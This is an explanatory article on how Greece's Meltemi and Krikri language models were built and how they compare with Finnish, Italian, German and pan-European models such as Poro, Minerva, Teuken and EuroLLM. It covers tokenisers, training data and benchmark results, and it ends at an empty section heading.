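# Greece's Meltemi and Krikri among Europe's national and multilingual language models

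## How Greece's Meltemi and Krikri were built

Meltemi and Krikri are language models for Greek. The Institute for Language and Speech Processing (ILSP), part of the Athena Research Center in Athens, released Meltemi in March 2024 and Krikri in February 2025. Meltemi is named after a dry summer wind on the Aegean, and Krikri after a wild goat of Crete. A language model predicts how a text continues, using parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meltemi has about 7 billion parameters and Krikri about 8 billion, so both are small compared with commercial systems. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters. ILSP has about 140 people and, according to its *Annual Activity Report 2025* (2025), competes for 83% of its funding, mostly EU research grants.

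ILSP built both models from other developers' base models, which had learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. It trained them further on new text, most of it Greek, a process called continual pretraining. Meltemi is based on Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI, and Krikri on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Without modification, such models wrote poor Greek. Neither company has published much about its training text, but Roussis, Voukoutis and colleagues (2025), in *Krikri*, infer from Llama 3.1's output that it was trained on too little Greek. The model had trained on trillions of words and word-pieces but still struggled to write a coherent Greek passage. Greek also took more computing to process than English because of how the models split up text.

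European teams have found three ways round this. ILSP and teams in Finland and Italy chose adaptation, making a model for a language by continual pretraining of an existing one. Others train a national model from scratch, starting from random parameter values. Still others train a shared multilingual model from scratch for many European languages together.

ILSP continued pretraining an existing model instead of training one from scratch, partly to save money. In the lecture *Training the Greek LLM Meltemi*, the institute's director, Katsouros (2025), describes training from scratch as complex and demanding in both computing and data, and continual pretraining as cheaper. Katsouros also claims that adaptation can produce a better model than training from scratch, because abilities the base model gained in other languages carry over to Greek. The lecture does not test this expectation against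 a Greek model trained from scratch. ILSP chose Mistral 7B as the base because it performed well for its size at the time and had a permissive licence.

### Why Greek cost more to process

A tokeniser is a program that splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary and may be a word, part of a word or a single character. A tokeniser's fertility is the average number of tokens it produces per word. Lower fertility is better because the model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so a text split into twice as many tokens takes about twice as much computation to train on and to generate.

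ILSP measured fertility on Greek and English samples of about 2 million words each. For a 1,000-word Greek text, the results work out as follows.

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Tokens per Greek word | Tokens for 1,000 Greek words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 6.80 | 6,800 |
| Meltemi 7B | 61,362 | 1.52 | 1,520 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 2.73 | 2,730 |
| Krikri 8B | 149,248 | 1.65 | 1,650 |

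Mistral's tokeniser had no useful Greek word-pieces and spelled most words out letter by letter. English took it only 1.49 tokens per word. Adding Greek tokens to the vocabulary cut the bill for the same Greek text by 78%. On Llama 3.1 the same operation saved 40%, which is still a lot, but Meta's larger vocabulary had already done much of the job. (Roussis and colleagues describe Llama's treatment of Greek as generally character-level too, which is hard to square with a figure of 2.73, since Greek words are longer than that.)

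Fertility also affects how much Greek a model can take in. Meltemi's context window, the longest stretch of text it can consider, is 8,192 tokens. That is about 5,400 Greek words with the new vocabulary and would have been about 1,200 with the old one. Krikri's window is 128,000 tokens, or roughly 80,000 Greek words.

### Meltemi step by step

Meltemi has two versions, and published figures often belong to different ones. Athena Research Center's *Athena proudly announces the launch of Meltemi!* (2024) describes version 1 and reports an average improvement of 14.9% over Mistral 7B. It gives 28.5 billion tokens of text, but that counts only the Greek; with English and parallel text (the same passage in both languages), the corpus came to nearly 40 billion. The later paper *Meltemi* (Voukoutis, Roussis and colleagues, 2024) describes the corpus of version 1.5, which has 43.4 billion tokens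 of Greek, 10.5 billion of English and 0.6 billion of parallel text, or 54.5 billion in all. It reports a gain of 20.2 percentage points on Greek tests.

Most of the jump from 14.9 to 20.2 came from something other than the extra Greek text. When Katsouros compared the two versions on the same six tests, version 1 averaged 51.4% and version 1.5 averaged 52.8%. That is a gain of 1.4 points with 50% more Greek text. Mistral 7B averaged 32.5%.

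The Greek text came from Wikipedia, EU law, parliamentary proceedings, theses in university repositories and large collections of web pages. The team inspected each source by hand and cleaned each one differently. It removed pages from about 500 blacklisted addresses, as well as documents that were shorter than 300 characters, contained a "word" of more than 60 characters (usually a sign that PDF extraction had run words together), or contained two or more entries from a list of Greek obscenities. For some sources, the team also scored each paragraph for fluency with a small statistical model of Greek and removed those below a threshold.

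The team then removed near-copies using MinHash, which breaks each document into a set of overlapping runs of five units and condenses that set into a signature of 128 numbers. The proportion of numbers that match between two signatures estimates the overlap between their sets, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. The team counted documents as duplicates if their overlap was at least 0.8. It ran this check within each source that still needed it, then across the whole corpus, because the same law or news story tends to appear in several collections.

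Once the corpus was ready, the developers added the new vocabulary to the model. A model represents each token by an embedding, a row of numbers (4,096 in Mistral 7B), and the roughly 29,000 new Greek tokens had none. According to Voukoutis and colleagues, each new embedding started as an average of old ones. If the original tokeniser would have split the new token into k old tokens with embeddings e₁ to eₖ, the starting value was (e₁ + … + eₖ)/k. Katsouros gives a conflicting account, in which the starting values were drawn at random from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the old embeddings. Krikri's builders later used averaging.

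Either way, the starting values are crude. If the whole model trained at once, the large corrections they need would spread to parameters that were working well and damage them. So the team first froze everything else and trained only the new embeddings and the matching part of the output layer, for 2,500 steps of 1.5 million tokens each.

The team then unfroze the rest of the model. This risked catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. One defence was the English text that made up a fifth of the corpus. Another was the learning rate, which sets how large a correction the model makes at each step. Pretraining normally ends with a very low rate, at which a model would learn little from new data, but resuming with too high a rate overwrites what it learned before. The team raised the rate over 248 steps to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, then lowered it along a cosine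 curve to a tenth of that. This stage ran for 24,800 steps of 4.5 million tokens each, for a total of about 112 billion tokens, or roughly two passes over the corpus.

The team trained Meltemi on eight Nvidia H100 processors rented from Amazon's cloud. Katsouros puts the final run at about 17 days and the whole effort at 25, counting experiments and failed runs, with an energy use of about 2,300 kWh. The team had reserved the hardware for fixed dates, so the code had to work when they arrived. It based most of its decisions on the literature and intuition because it lacked the resources to test each one. The recipe as a whole worked for Greek, but without those tests no one can tell which parts of it were necessary.

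It did not fully preserve the model's English performance. The average over six English tests fell from 60.4% to 54.4%, with the largest drop in school arithmetic, from 34.5% to 22.1%. Voukoutis and colleagues attribute the decline to the limited capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model and the difference in style between their texts and those Mistral had used.

The last step turned the base model into a chat model. The team took 12 public preference datasets, in which each entry holds an instruction, a better response and a worse one, and machine-translated them into Greek. After removing ties and bad translations, it had 89,730 Greek entries, to which it added 7,342 in English. The team trained the model on these with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which teaches the model to produce the better response and lowers the odds of the worse one in the same pass. This took two days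 on four much cheaper processors. The weak point of the approach was that a chat model trained on text translated from English learns to write like a translation. Avoiding this was one of ILSP's next aims.

### What Krikri changed

Roussis and colleagues trace Meltemi's limits to its base model and to the simple chat training of the time. Changing the base model alone brought a large gain. ILSP later retested the models with newer software, whose scores do not match the earlier ones. Llama 3.1 8B, with no Greek training, averaged 48.7% on the Greek tests, and Meltemi 1.5 averaged 47.9%, according to ILSP's *Llama-Krikri-8B-Base*.

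The new corpus held 91 billion tokens after filtering: 56.7 billion of Greek, 21 billion of English, 5.5 billion of parallel text and 7.8 billion of mathematics and program code. The Greek share fell from nearly 80% in Meltemi to 62%, and the rest was included largely to preserve Llama's existing abilities. The parallel text now also covered French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, which Meta had included in Llama's chat training. For Greek, the team added the Government Gazette, school books, open university textbooks and a good deal of Ancient Greek.

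It then upsampled the corpus to 110 billion tokens by repeating long documents, encyclopaedia articles, dialogue, and legal, scientific and medical writing.

ILSP added 20,992 tokens to the tokeniser: 15,000 for general Greek, 4,000 for law, 1,000 for science, 500 for literature and 492 for Ancient Greek. It kept adding tokens in each field until fertility, the average number of tokens per word, stopped falling much. Fertility fell from 2.82 to 1.54 for legal Greek, and from 3.77 to 2.15 for Ancient Greek, which has extra accents and breathings.

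Krikri's training began as Meltemi's had. The new tokens' embeddings started as averages of existing ones, and a first phase, which used 5 billion tokens for Krikri, trained only those new embeddings. The rest of the training was more elaborate. Chunks of mostly Greek text alternated with chunks of English, parallel text and code. The mixture changed gradually, which is thought to disrupt a model less than a sudden change. It started close to the presumed make-up of Llama's own training data, with more English and simpler Greek, and moved toward the actual proportions of the corpus, with English and code returning at intervals. Training ran on 16 Nvidia H200 processors for about 50 days, or about 800 processor-days, compared with about 136 for Meltemi's final run.

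A short final phase, called annealing, followed. The team picked 3.5 billion tokens of its best text and tried the phase with and without another 189 million tokens of synthetic questions. Google's Gemma 2, a chat model with 27 billion parameters, wrote the questions from selected documents, along with an answer and reasoning for each. Roussis and colleagues give the average scores at every stage, in per cent.

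| Stage | Greek | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unadapted | 48.7 | 66.2 |
| After continual pretraining | 57.4 | 62.2 |
| After the final phase, selected text only | 58.0 | 63.4 |
| After the final phase, with synthetic questions | 59.5 | 67.0 |

Continual pretraining accounts for 8.7 of the 10.8 points gained in Greek. It also lowered the English score by 4 points, so the careful schedule had not prevented forgetting on its own. The English score recovered by 4.8 points at the end, but 3.6 of those points appeared only when Gemma's questions were included in the training data, even though that dataset was less than a five-hundredth the size of the main corpus.

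Krikri's gain over Llama 3.1 in average English score comes entirely from one of the six tests, Belebele, where the model reads a short passage and picks the right answer to a question about it. Krikri scored 79.8% on Belebele, up from Llama 3.1's 71.5%. It was slightly below Llama 3.1 on four of the other tests and slightly above it on the fifth, and its average across those five was 0.9 points lower. Part of the recovery in English may come from practice on questions and answers drawn from documents, which are very close to what Belebele tests. "Improved English" is therefore probably too strong, though the forgetting was mild and far smaller than in Meltemi.

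### Teaching Krikri to follow instructions

For the chat version, ILSP aimed to rely less on translation. Some of the data was still English material translated into Greek and corrected, but Gemma 2 also wrote new Greek answers to translated questions, and the team generated whole exchanges with a technique called MAGPIE. A chat model's input normally has a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's words. Given only the marker, the model generates a plausible question, which it can then answer as usual. Repeating this many times produces instructions originally written in Greek. A separate scoring model, also derived from Gemma 2, rated the results, and the team kept the better ones.

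Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce good answers. ILSP did this in two rounds, the first on about 857,000 instruction–answer pairs and the second on about 638,000 of higher quality. Somewhat more than half the pairs in each round were English. ILSP then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), using about 92,000 preference entries split almost evenly between Greek and English. Like ORPO, DPO makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, but it works on a model that has already learned to follow instructions. ILSP's version also corrects for length, so that the model does not learn to favour answers merely because they are longer or shorter. Some entries pair a freshly written Greek answer with a translated one, which trains the model to avoid the stiffness of translated text.

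Much of Krikri's behaviour therefore comes from Gemma 2, which generated the questions in the final phase and many of the chat answers. A model derived from Gemma 2 did the grading. Gemma 2 and the model from which Krikri was adapted come from two different American companies.

### Later versions

ILSP has since released variants for different uses. *Llama-Krikri-8B-Instruct-v1.5*, a chat model, went through a second round of DPO on responses sampled and scored to resemble the model's current output. It converses better in Greek, scoring 8.16 out of 10 with GPT-4o as judge, compared with 7.96 for the first version. But it follows exact instructions, such as a minimum number of words, less well, and its Greek score on these fell from 67.5% to 61.2%. ILSP therefore offers it as an alternative to the first version, which remains available. Krikri Chat and its Thinking Preview followed in 2025.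 ILSP describes them as hybrids that can answer directly or first write out their reasoning in Greek.

*VOX-KRIKRI* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2025) adds speech to Krikri by connecting it to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. It takes Whisper's internal states from just before the words are produced and feeds them into one of Krikri's 32 layers, where each text position can draw on a weighted mixture of them. Passing Krikri the finished transcript would be simpler, but would lose information about Whisper's uncertainty. For live captioning, the model must not use later speech, so with S speech states and T text tokens, token t may use only the states up to position (S/T) × t, rounded down. With 60 states and 20 tokens, for example, token 10 can use states up to position 30.

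The team trained the combined Whisper and Krikri model on roughly 3,300 hours of Greek speech, using the European supercomputer LEONARDO in Italy. Joining the two models at layer 21 worked best overall. On podcasts, the share of wrong words fell from 17.3% with Whisper alone to 12.1%, and the average relative improvement over five test sets was about 20%. However, podcasts made up more than 90% of the training hours, and the Whisper model used for comparison was not trained further on any of these recordings. Some of the gain may therefore come from the additional Greek audio rather than the join with Krikri. A Whisper model trained on the same recordings would be a fairer comparison.

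## How Finnish, Italian, German and pan-European projects built their models

### Finland: two models from scratch, then an adaptation

The TurkuNLP research group at the University of Turku and the company Silo AI, which AMD later bought, have tried all three approaches. They were short of text because Finnish has fewer than six million native speakers. An earlier Turku project, FinGPT, had gathered only about 40 billion tokens of Finnish. It trained its models on Finnish alone, repeating that text about eight times, and the model with 8 billion parameters outscored the one with 13 billion. Larger models normally do better, so the researchers took this as a sign that they had too little Finnish text.

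Poro 34B is named after the Finnish word for reindeer. In *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues (2024) describe training it from scratch on 1 trillion tokens, only about 13% of them Finnish. The training data included four copies of the 32 billion Finnish tokens that the team could legally share, because earlier research had found that further repetition quickly loses its value. Slightly over half the tokens were English, about a third program code, and just under 1% English–Finnish translations. The team kept to two human languages because models trained on very many tend to do worse in each. It would have liked to include a language related to Finnish, but Finnish has no large close relative.

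On FIN-bench, a set of Finnish tests, Poro 34B scored 66.3%, against 49.7% for the best FinGPT model. Poro overtook FinGPT a tenth of the way through training, after about 13 billion tokens of Finnish, compared with the 300 billion tokens used to train FinGPT. Poro is also four times as large as that FinGPT model, which must explain some of the lead, though extra size had not improved FinGPT's score. But Poro was barely better at predicting Finnish text. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about what comes next, was 1.89 per character, compared with 1.92 for the larger FinGPT. Training on English and code seems to have improved Poro's ability at tasks more than its command of Finnish.

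Poro 34B was trained on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, using 512 AMD processors, according to AMD's *Europe's Open Language Model Poro*. Training on 1 trillion tokens would take about 66 days at the speed Luukkonen and colleagues report. They estimate that the processors used 448 MWh, nearly 200 times the energy ILSP reports for Meltemi.

The next family, Viking, added Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. According to the announcement in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Viking 7B/13B/33B* (2024), the models have 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, and the team again trained from scratch on LUMI, using a corpus of 2 trillion tokens and up to 1,024 processors. The developers first announced Viking as "Poro 2", a step towards covering all European languages, so older articles about Poro 2 refer to Viking rather than the model that now has that name.

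The current Poro 2, from June 2025, adapts Llama 3.1 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Zosa, Luoma and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Pretraining*, give cost as one reason for adapting an existing model, as ILSP did. Their other reason was experimental evidence. When they adapted several base models to Finnish, a model's prior ability in English best predicted the result. Llama 3.1 8B consistently adapted better than multilingual models with weaker English.

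This extends the reasoning behind Poro 34B. If much of a Finnish model's ability comes from English, a small team may as well start from the strongest English model it can get. Llama 3.1 had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as Poro 34B.

### Poro 2 and Krikri: the same base model, different choices

The first Finnish trial used 50 billion tokens, 70% of them Finnish. Average Finnish scores rose by about 6 points, but English scores fell by about 10, with the largest drop in mathematics. In a further run, the team replaced the code, which made up 4% of the mix, with mathematical text. This largely preserved mathematics scores in English and improved them in Finnish, although the added text was mostly English.

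The team also compared three public collections of Finnish web text. FineWeb2 gave the best results and HPLT v2, the largest, gave the weakest. Repeating the Finnish text two or three times didn't reliably improve results and steadily worsened the model's English, so the team used the text only once in the final run. The resulting data mix looks quite different from the one Roussis and colleagues used for Krikri.

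| | Krikri 8B | Poro 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Greek or Finnish | 66 billion tokens (60%) | 50 billion (30%) |
| English | 25 billion (23%) | 50 billion (30%) |
| Parallel text | 9 billion (8%) | none |
| Mathematics and code | 10 billion (9%) | 66 billion (40%) |
| Total | 110 billion | 165 billion |
| Tokens added to Llama's vocabulary | 20,992 | none |
| Context length in training | 128,000 tokens | 8,192 tokens |

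The Finnish team tested parallel text and left it out because it improved translation slightly and nothing else. ILSP kept it.

Zosa and colleagues kept Llama's tokeniser, which avoided a separate phase of training new embeddings. They acknowledge that it splits Finnish less efficiently than Poro 34B's tokeniser did, which makes the model more expensive to run and may slightly limit its quality, but they judged it good enough. The decision was easier for Finnish than it would have been for Greek, because Finnish uses the Latin alphabet, as does most of the text from which Meta built Llama's vocabulary.

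The short context left Poro 2 without Llama's ability to handle long documents, according to AMD's *Enabling Language-specific Reasoning in Multilingual Models with Reinforcement Learning*. Restoring that ability took training on about 4 billion more tokens, mostly from long Finnish and English documents. The resulting model, Poro 2 8B Long, came out in August 2026 with a window of 131,072 tokens.

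Zosa and colleagues report these averages for the base models, in per cent.

| Model | Finnish before | Finnish after | English before | English after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 2 8B | 39.2 | 50.0 | 67.0 | 61.5 |
| Poro 2 70B | 60.3 | 64.2 | 73.3 | 73.8 |

The 70-billion-parameter model gained less because it started with much better Finnish. It lost almost none of its English ability. Both sizes got worse at programming, even though code made up 30% of the new text. On a standard test, the larger model solved 48.8% of problems on its first attempt, down from 57.3%. Zosa and colleagues suspect that the code they trained on differed from Meta's in kind or quality, but they could not check this without Meta's training data.

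The smaller model's reported loss in English is doubtful. Nearly all of it comes from one arithmetic test, GSM8K, on which Llama 3.1 8B supposedly scored 78.0% before adaptation and 54.8% after. LumiOpen's *Llama Poro 2 Long Base*, a later model card from the same project, lists 50.3% for unadapted Llama and 54.6% for Poro 2. The 78.0% may be the score of Meta's chat version. On the card's five English tests, Poro 2 8B averages 60.4% and Llama 59.0%, so adaptation probably did not make the model worse at English, and adaptation with a balanced mix looks better than its developers first reported.

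The team still used Poro 34B to translate English instructions into Finnish, then used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to write the answers directly in Finnish. The resulting 8-billion-parameter chat model tied with Llama 3.3 70B in Finnish conversation, with GPT-4o as judge. AMD's *Extending Context and Exploring Multilingual Reasoning with Poro 2 Long* (2026) also introduces a preview model that reasons about mathematics in Finnish, and announces a more capable Poro 3 for later in the year.

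### Italy: Minerva and the adapted Llamas

Italian developers have far more text to work with. Minerva, from Sapienza University in Rome, began in 2024 as a family of models with up to 3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model followed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of that model's behaviour, reports that it was trained from scratch on 2.48 trillion tokens, with 1.14 trillion each of Italian and English and 200 billion of code. The Italian text alone is about 20 times the Greek in Krikri's corpus and 36 times the Finnish available for Poro 34B. There was enough Italian to match the English evenly, which in Greek or Finnish would have required either a much smaller corpus or a great deal of repetition.

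Minerva uses Mistral's architecture but none of its trained parameters. Its vocabulary of 51,200 tokens gives comparable space to Italian and English, and it uses fewer tokens per word than Mistral's on both kinds of text its developers tested.

The LLaMAntino models instead adapt an existing model. *The Invalsi Benchmarks* (2024) describes them as Llama 2 with continual pretraining and fine-tuning on Italian, using a method called QLoRA. QLoRA compresses and freezes the original parameters and trains only a small correction. A layer with parameter matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while a 4,096 by 16 matrix B and a 16 by 4,096 matrix A together hold 131,072. This lets a group with very little hardware adapt a model, but it limits how far the model can change. ILSP and the Finnish team updated every parameter.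 The LLaMAntino developers then made ANITA by fine-tuning Llama 3, using DPO, the preference method that ILSP also used for Krikri.

Whether such a model counts as Italian is disputed. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026) rejects the label "Italian models" for most of the field because of the language and culture represented in the training data. It treats Minerva separately because its developers built it from scratch, but still classifies it as "mixed".

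"Mixed" is a fair description, and it fits the chat version even better. Minerva's developers name four English instruction datasets, two of them generated by larger models, and only two that contribute Italian. Training from scratch gave Sapienza control over the base model's training data, but the developers still lacked a supply of Italian conversations. ILSP faced the same gap and filled it with Gemma 2.

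Replacing an existing model's vocabulary is a compromise between these approaches. *Optimizing LLMs for Italian* (2025) studies this method as a way to lower fertility and make models more efficient. Replacement can also make a model smaller, whereas ILSP's models grew because it only added tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and stores 4,096 numbers for each in its input embeddings and another 4,096 in its output layer. Together these make up about 1.05 billion of its 8 billion parameters. A vocabulary the size of Minerva's would need 0.42 billion. However, replacement removes tokens that are useful for other languages.

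Two Italian companies have trained from scratch as well, Almawave with Velvet and iGenius with Italia, so the approach is not confined to universities.

### Teuken: one tokeniser for 24 languages

OpenGPT-X, a German consortium of research institutes and companies with government funding from 2022 to 2025, trained Teuken, a 7-billion-parameter model that covers all 24 official EU languages. In *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct*, Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2024) first argue that a tokeniser designed around English splits text in other languages into more tokens, as it does with Greek, and so requires more computation. Fewer words also fit in the context window, which gives the model less chance to learn how distant parts of a document relate. A team that adapts an English-centred model must either accept these drawbacks or extend the vocabulary itself, as ILSP did.

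Teuken's developers trained their tokeniser on an equal number of documents from each language, so Maltese counted for as much as German. They then measured fertility on the same 2,000 sentences translated into every language. In 19 of the 24 languages, its fertility was similar to or lower than that of the other tokenisers they tried. The benefit was greatest in languages with long words, such as Finnish, Hungarian and German.

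The text for training the model itself was divided much less equally. Ali and colleagues put the non-English share at around 60%, but that includes program code. By their token counts, the whole corpus of 6.08 trillion tokens is 46% English, 9% code and 45% the other 23 languages combined. Greek has 83 billion tokens, or 1.4%. That is more Greek than Krikri's 66 billion, although the two tokenisers count differently. A shared model can therefore include plenty of Greek even when most of its training text is not Greek.

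This approach has no obvious alternative for the smallest languages. Teuken's corpus has 4.3 billion tokens of Maltese and 0.7 billion of Irish, far too little to train a separate model for either. A shared model can include them with almost no extra training and apply what it learns from other languages.

Ali and colleagues have evidence that this transfer happens. After 2.85 trillion tokens, they continued training one copy of the model on the usual mixture and switched another to English-only educational web pages. By 3 trillion tokens, the English-only copy was ahead by an average of 3% across languages and tests. This supports the case for adaptation just as much, since adaptation can start from a strong English model, as the Finnish team's did.

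Teuken's headline scores also need careful reading. Its chat version averages 55.9% over 15 less widely spoken EU languages, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B's chat version at 53.8%, but its base model trails Llama's by 51.1% to 52.7%. Teuken's lead therefore comes from chat training, which included English and German examples from the datasets behind two of the four tests. On MMLU, a test of school and university knowledge not among those datasets, Teuken scored 44.3% both before and after chat training, while Llama's chat version scored 55.4%.

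The training took 812,321 processor-hours (about 34,000 processor-days) on the JUWELS supercomputer at Jülich, an average of roughly 1,400 processor-days for each of the 24 languages. Krikri took about 800 processor-days in total, on newer and faster chips.

### EuroLLM: more languages and more translation

EuroLLM is a joint project of universities and companies in several countries, including Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, Paris-Saclay and Edinburgh. It covers the 24 EU languages and 11 others, including Norwegian, Ukrainian, Arabic and Chinese. Part of its builders' case for it is that most leading open-weight models come with little information about their training data, and the fully open ones tend to favour English. With *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the team released its multilingual web text and training code along with the model.

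The model trained on about 4 trillion tokens in three phases. The first used 3.6 trillion at a constant learning rate. Over the next 400 billion, the rate fell to a tenth of its peak, and in the last phase it fell to zero. The team scored its multilingual web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, sorted them into three tiers and kept the highest-scoring tier for the last phase, when smaller weight updates help a model fit good text.

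Parallel text has a bigger role here than in Poro 2. The team collected sentence pairs from dozens of sources, such as the European Parliament's proceedings, and discarded those that scored too low on automatic quality checks. Every pair has English on one side, so Greek and Finnish are never paired directly. The team added whole translated documents in the second and third phases.

EuroLLM-22B followed models of 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. It has 54 layers, up from 42 in the 9B model, and each token's embedding has 6,144 numbers instead of 4,096. The team applied the quality tiers from the start, rather than only in the last two phases as with the 9B. They also lengthened the context window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. The model marks the position p of a token by rotating pairs of numbers through angles of p × θ^(−2i/d), where i identifies the pair and d is the number of values being rotated.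 The team raised θ from 10,000 to 1,000,000, which slows most of these rotations and keeps far-apart positions distinguishable.

On a general-knowledge test in the EU languages, the older 9B release of EuroLLM scored 55.0%, the current 9B model 61.5%, and EuroLLM-22B 65.6%. Better chat training and the longer context window together therefore added more than the increase in size did. Translation quality hardly changed at either step.

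The chat data contains about 10.6 million examples, 60% of them in English. Models including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama generated many of the answers, and a scorer based on Gemma 2 selected the best, much as at ILSP. So even a European model trained from scratch can learn how to respond to users from the output of American and Chinese models.

The EuroLLM team describes each source of its pretraining text but does not give Greek's share. It took web pages in Greek, among other languages, from four public collections that it pooled. For the last phase, it translated synthetic textbook-style material into eight languages, not including Greek.

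Ali and colleagues recommend Teuken as a base for further training in individual languages, and a Greek team could use EuroLLM in the same way. The Finnish experiments suggest that a base model shouldn't be chosen for its language coverage alone, but a multilingual one could still work if its English is strong enough.

### The models side by side

For adapted models, the token counts below cover only the additional pretraining.

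| Model | Starting point | Languages | Parameters | Training tokens | Computer | Licence | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltemi | Mistral 7B | Greek, English | 7 billion | 112 billion | Amazon cloud | Apache 2.0 | 1.5 (2024) |
| Krikri | Llama 3.1 8B | Greek, English | 8 billion | 110 billion | 16 Nvidia H200 processors | Llama 3.1 | Krikri Chat and Thinking Preview (2025) |
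| Poro 34B | From scratch | Finnish, English | 34 billion | 1 trillion | LUMI, Finland | Apache 2.0 | Poro 34B (2024) |
| Viking | From scratch | Five Nordic languages, English | 7, 13 and 33 billion | 2 trillion | LUMI, Finland | Apache 2.0 | Viking 33B |
| Poro 2 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Finnish, English | 8 and 70 billion | 165 billion | LUMI, Finland | Llama 3.1 | Poro 2 8B Long (2026) |
| Minerva | From scratch | Italian, English | 7 billion | 2.48 trillion | – | Open-weight | Instruct v1.0 |
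| LLaMAntino (ANITA) | Llama 3 8B | Italian, English | 8 billion | Fine-tuning only | – | Open-weight | ANITA (2024) |
| Teuken | From scratch | 24 EU languages | 7 billion | 6 trillion | JUWELS, Germany | v0.6 non-commercial; one v0.4 version Apache 2.0 | v0.6 |
| EuroLLM | From scratch | 24 EU languages and 11 others | 1.7, 9 and 22 billion | 4 trillion (9B and 22B) | EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputers | Open-weight | EuroLLM-22B (2026) |

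## Test results: how well the models handle their languages

Krikri is clearly better at Greek than Llama 3.1 8B, the model ILSP adapted to make it. It beats EuroLLM 9B, the shared European model closest to it in size, on some tests but not others. Several general models with no special Greek training now match or beat both Krikri and EuroLLM, and some of them are no larger.

### ILSP's own comparison

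The best result for adaptation comes from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as answering in more than 400 words. ILSP translated the prompts into Greek by hand. Roussis and colleagues report that Krikri's chat version scored 67.5%, EuroLLM 9B 51.3% and Llama 3.1 8B 45.8%. Krikri also beat Gemma 2 27B, which scored 63.2% and had generated many of Krikri's training examples.

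IFEval scores matter to anyone who needs a Greek model to follow instructions. But they measure little of a model's knowledge or style, since a reply can meet a required word count and still be nonsense.

ILSP used GPT-4o to judge the quality of the models' conversation. On a Greek version of MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, Krikri scored 7.96 out of 10, EuroLLM 9B 5.98 and Gemma 2 27B 8.23. On Arena-Hard, where the judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4o mini, Krikri won 31.8% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 4.0%. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version won 27.4%, a surprisingly low score for a model almost nine times Krikri's size. Roussis and colleagues cite research showing that an AI judge favours models trained on its own output, which would make GPT-4o mini look too good here.

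The tests' other weakness is that many are translated. A translated exam still has questions about American law and schools, and a model can do well on it using what it learned in English. Of the six Greek tests ILSP used for its base models, only a medical exam was originally written in Greek. Krikri beat Llama by 20.4 points on that exam and by an average of 8.9 points on the other five. Translated tests may therefore understate what Greek training adds, though one exam is weak evidence.

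### GreekMMLU: exam questions written in Greek

For *GreekMMLU*, Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) collected 21,805 multiple-choice questions from Greek school, university, professional and government exams instead of translating them from another language. They tested more than 80 models. The published results use the 16,857 questions that anyone can download. The team keeps the rest private so that developers cannot train on them, and the models rank almost identically on both sets. Random guessing scores about 30%.

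These are the scores for chat versions, in per cent, first with the question alone and then with five solved examples placed before it.

| Model | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Undisclosed | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 75.3 | 76.4 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22 billion | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 9 billion | 68.5 | 67.2 |
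| Qwen2.5 14B | 14 billion | 66.6 | 70.6 |
| Krikri 8B | 8 billion | 66.5 | 70.8 |
| Meltemi 1.5 | 7 billion | 60.9 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 59.6 | 64.7 |

Krikri beats Llama 3.1 8B by 6 or 7 points, with or without examples in the prompt. It trails EuroLLM 9B by 2 points without examples and leads by 3.6 with them. With this many questions, neither gap is likely to be chance, so which of the two scores higher depends on whether the prompt includes examples. On exam knowledge, then, adapting an existing model and training a shared multilingual one work about equally well at this size. EuroLLM-22B beats Krikri both with and without examples, but it is nearly three times as large.

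Meltemi's result supports adaptation less well. Without examples, its base version scored 53.1%, the same as the unadapted base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's next generation of small models had matched the result of ILSP's Greek training, though Meta had not targeted Greek.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the base version of Qwen3 8B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, outscored the base versions of Krikri and EuroLLM 9B. Qwen3 scored 68.8% without examples and 72.8% with them, Krikri scored 63.3% and 70.9%, and EuroLLM scored 66.3% and 65.2%. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that models built for Greek or for European languages consistently beat general ones of similar size.

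Greek training might still help on Greek subjects. Krikri's chat version led Llama's by 10 points on a group of questions about Greek history, mythology and traditions, compared with 7 points overall. With five examples in the prompt, Krikri's base version also beat Qwen3 8B on this group, 80.2% to 75.9%, though Qwen3 led without them. But the group is an odd measure of culture. The paper lists food safety, baking science and culinary operations under "Greek Traditions", which supplies 381 of the roughly 1,300 questions.

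GreekMMLU also casts doubt on the Arena-Hard result. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.1% on it without examples, almost 13 points more than Krikri. GPT-4o probably rewarded Krikri more for better Greek prose than for better answers.

### Six more Greek tests

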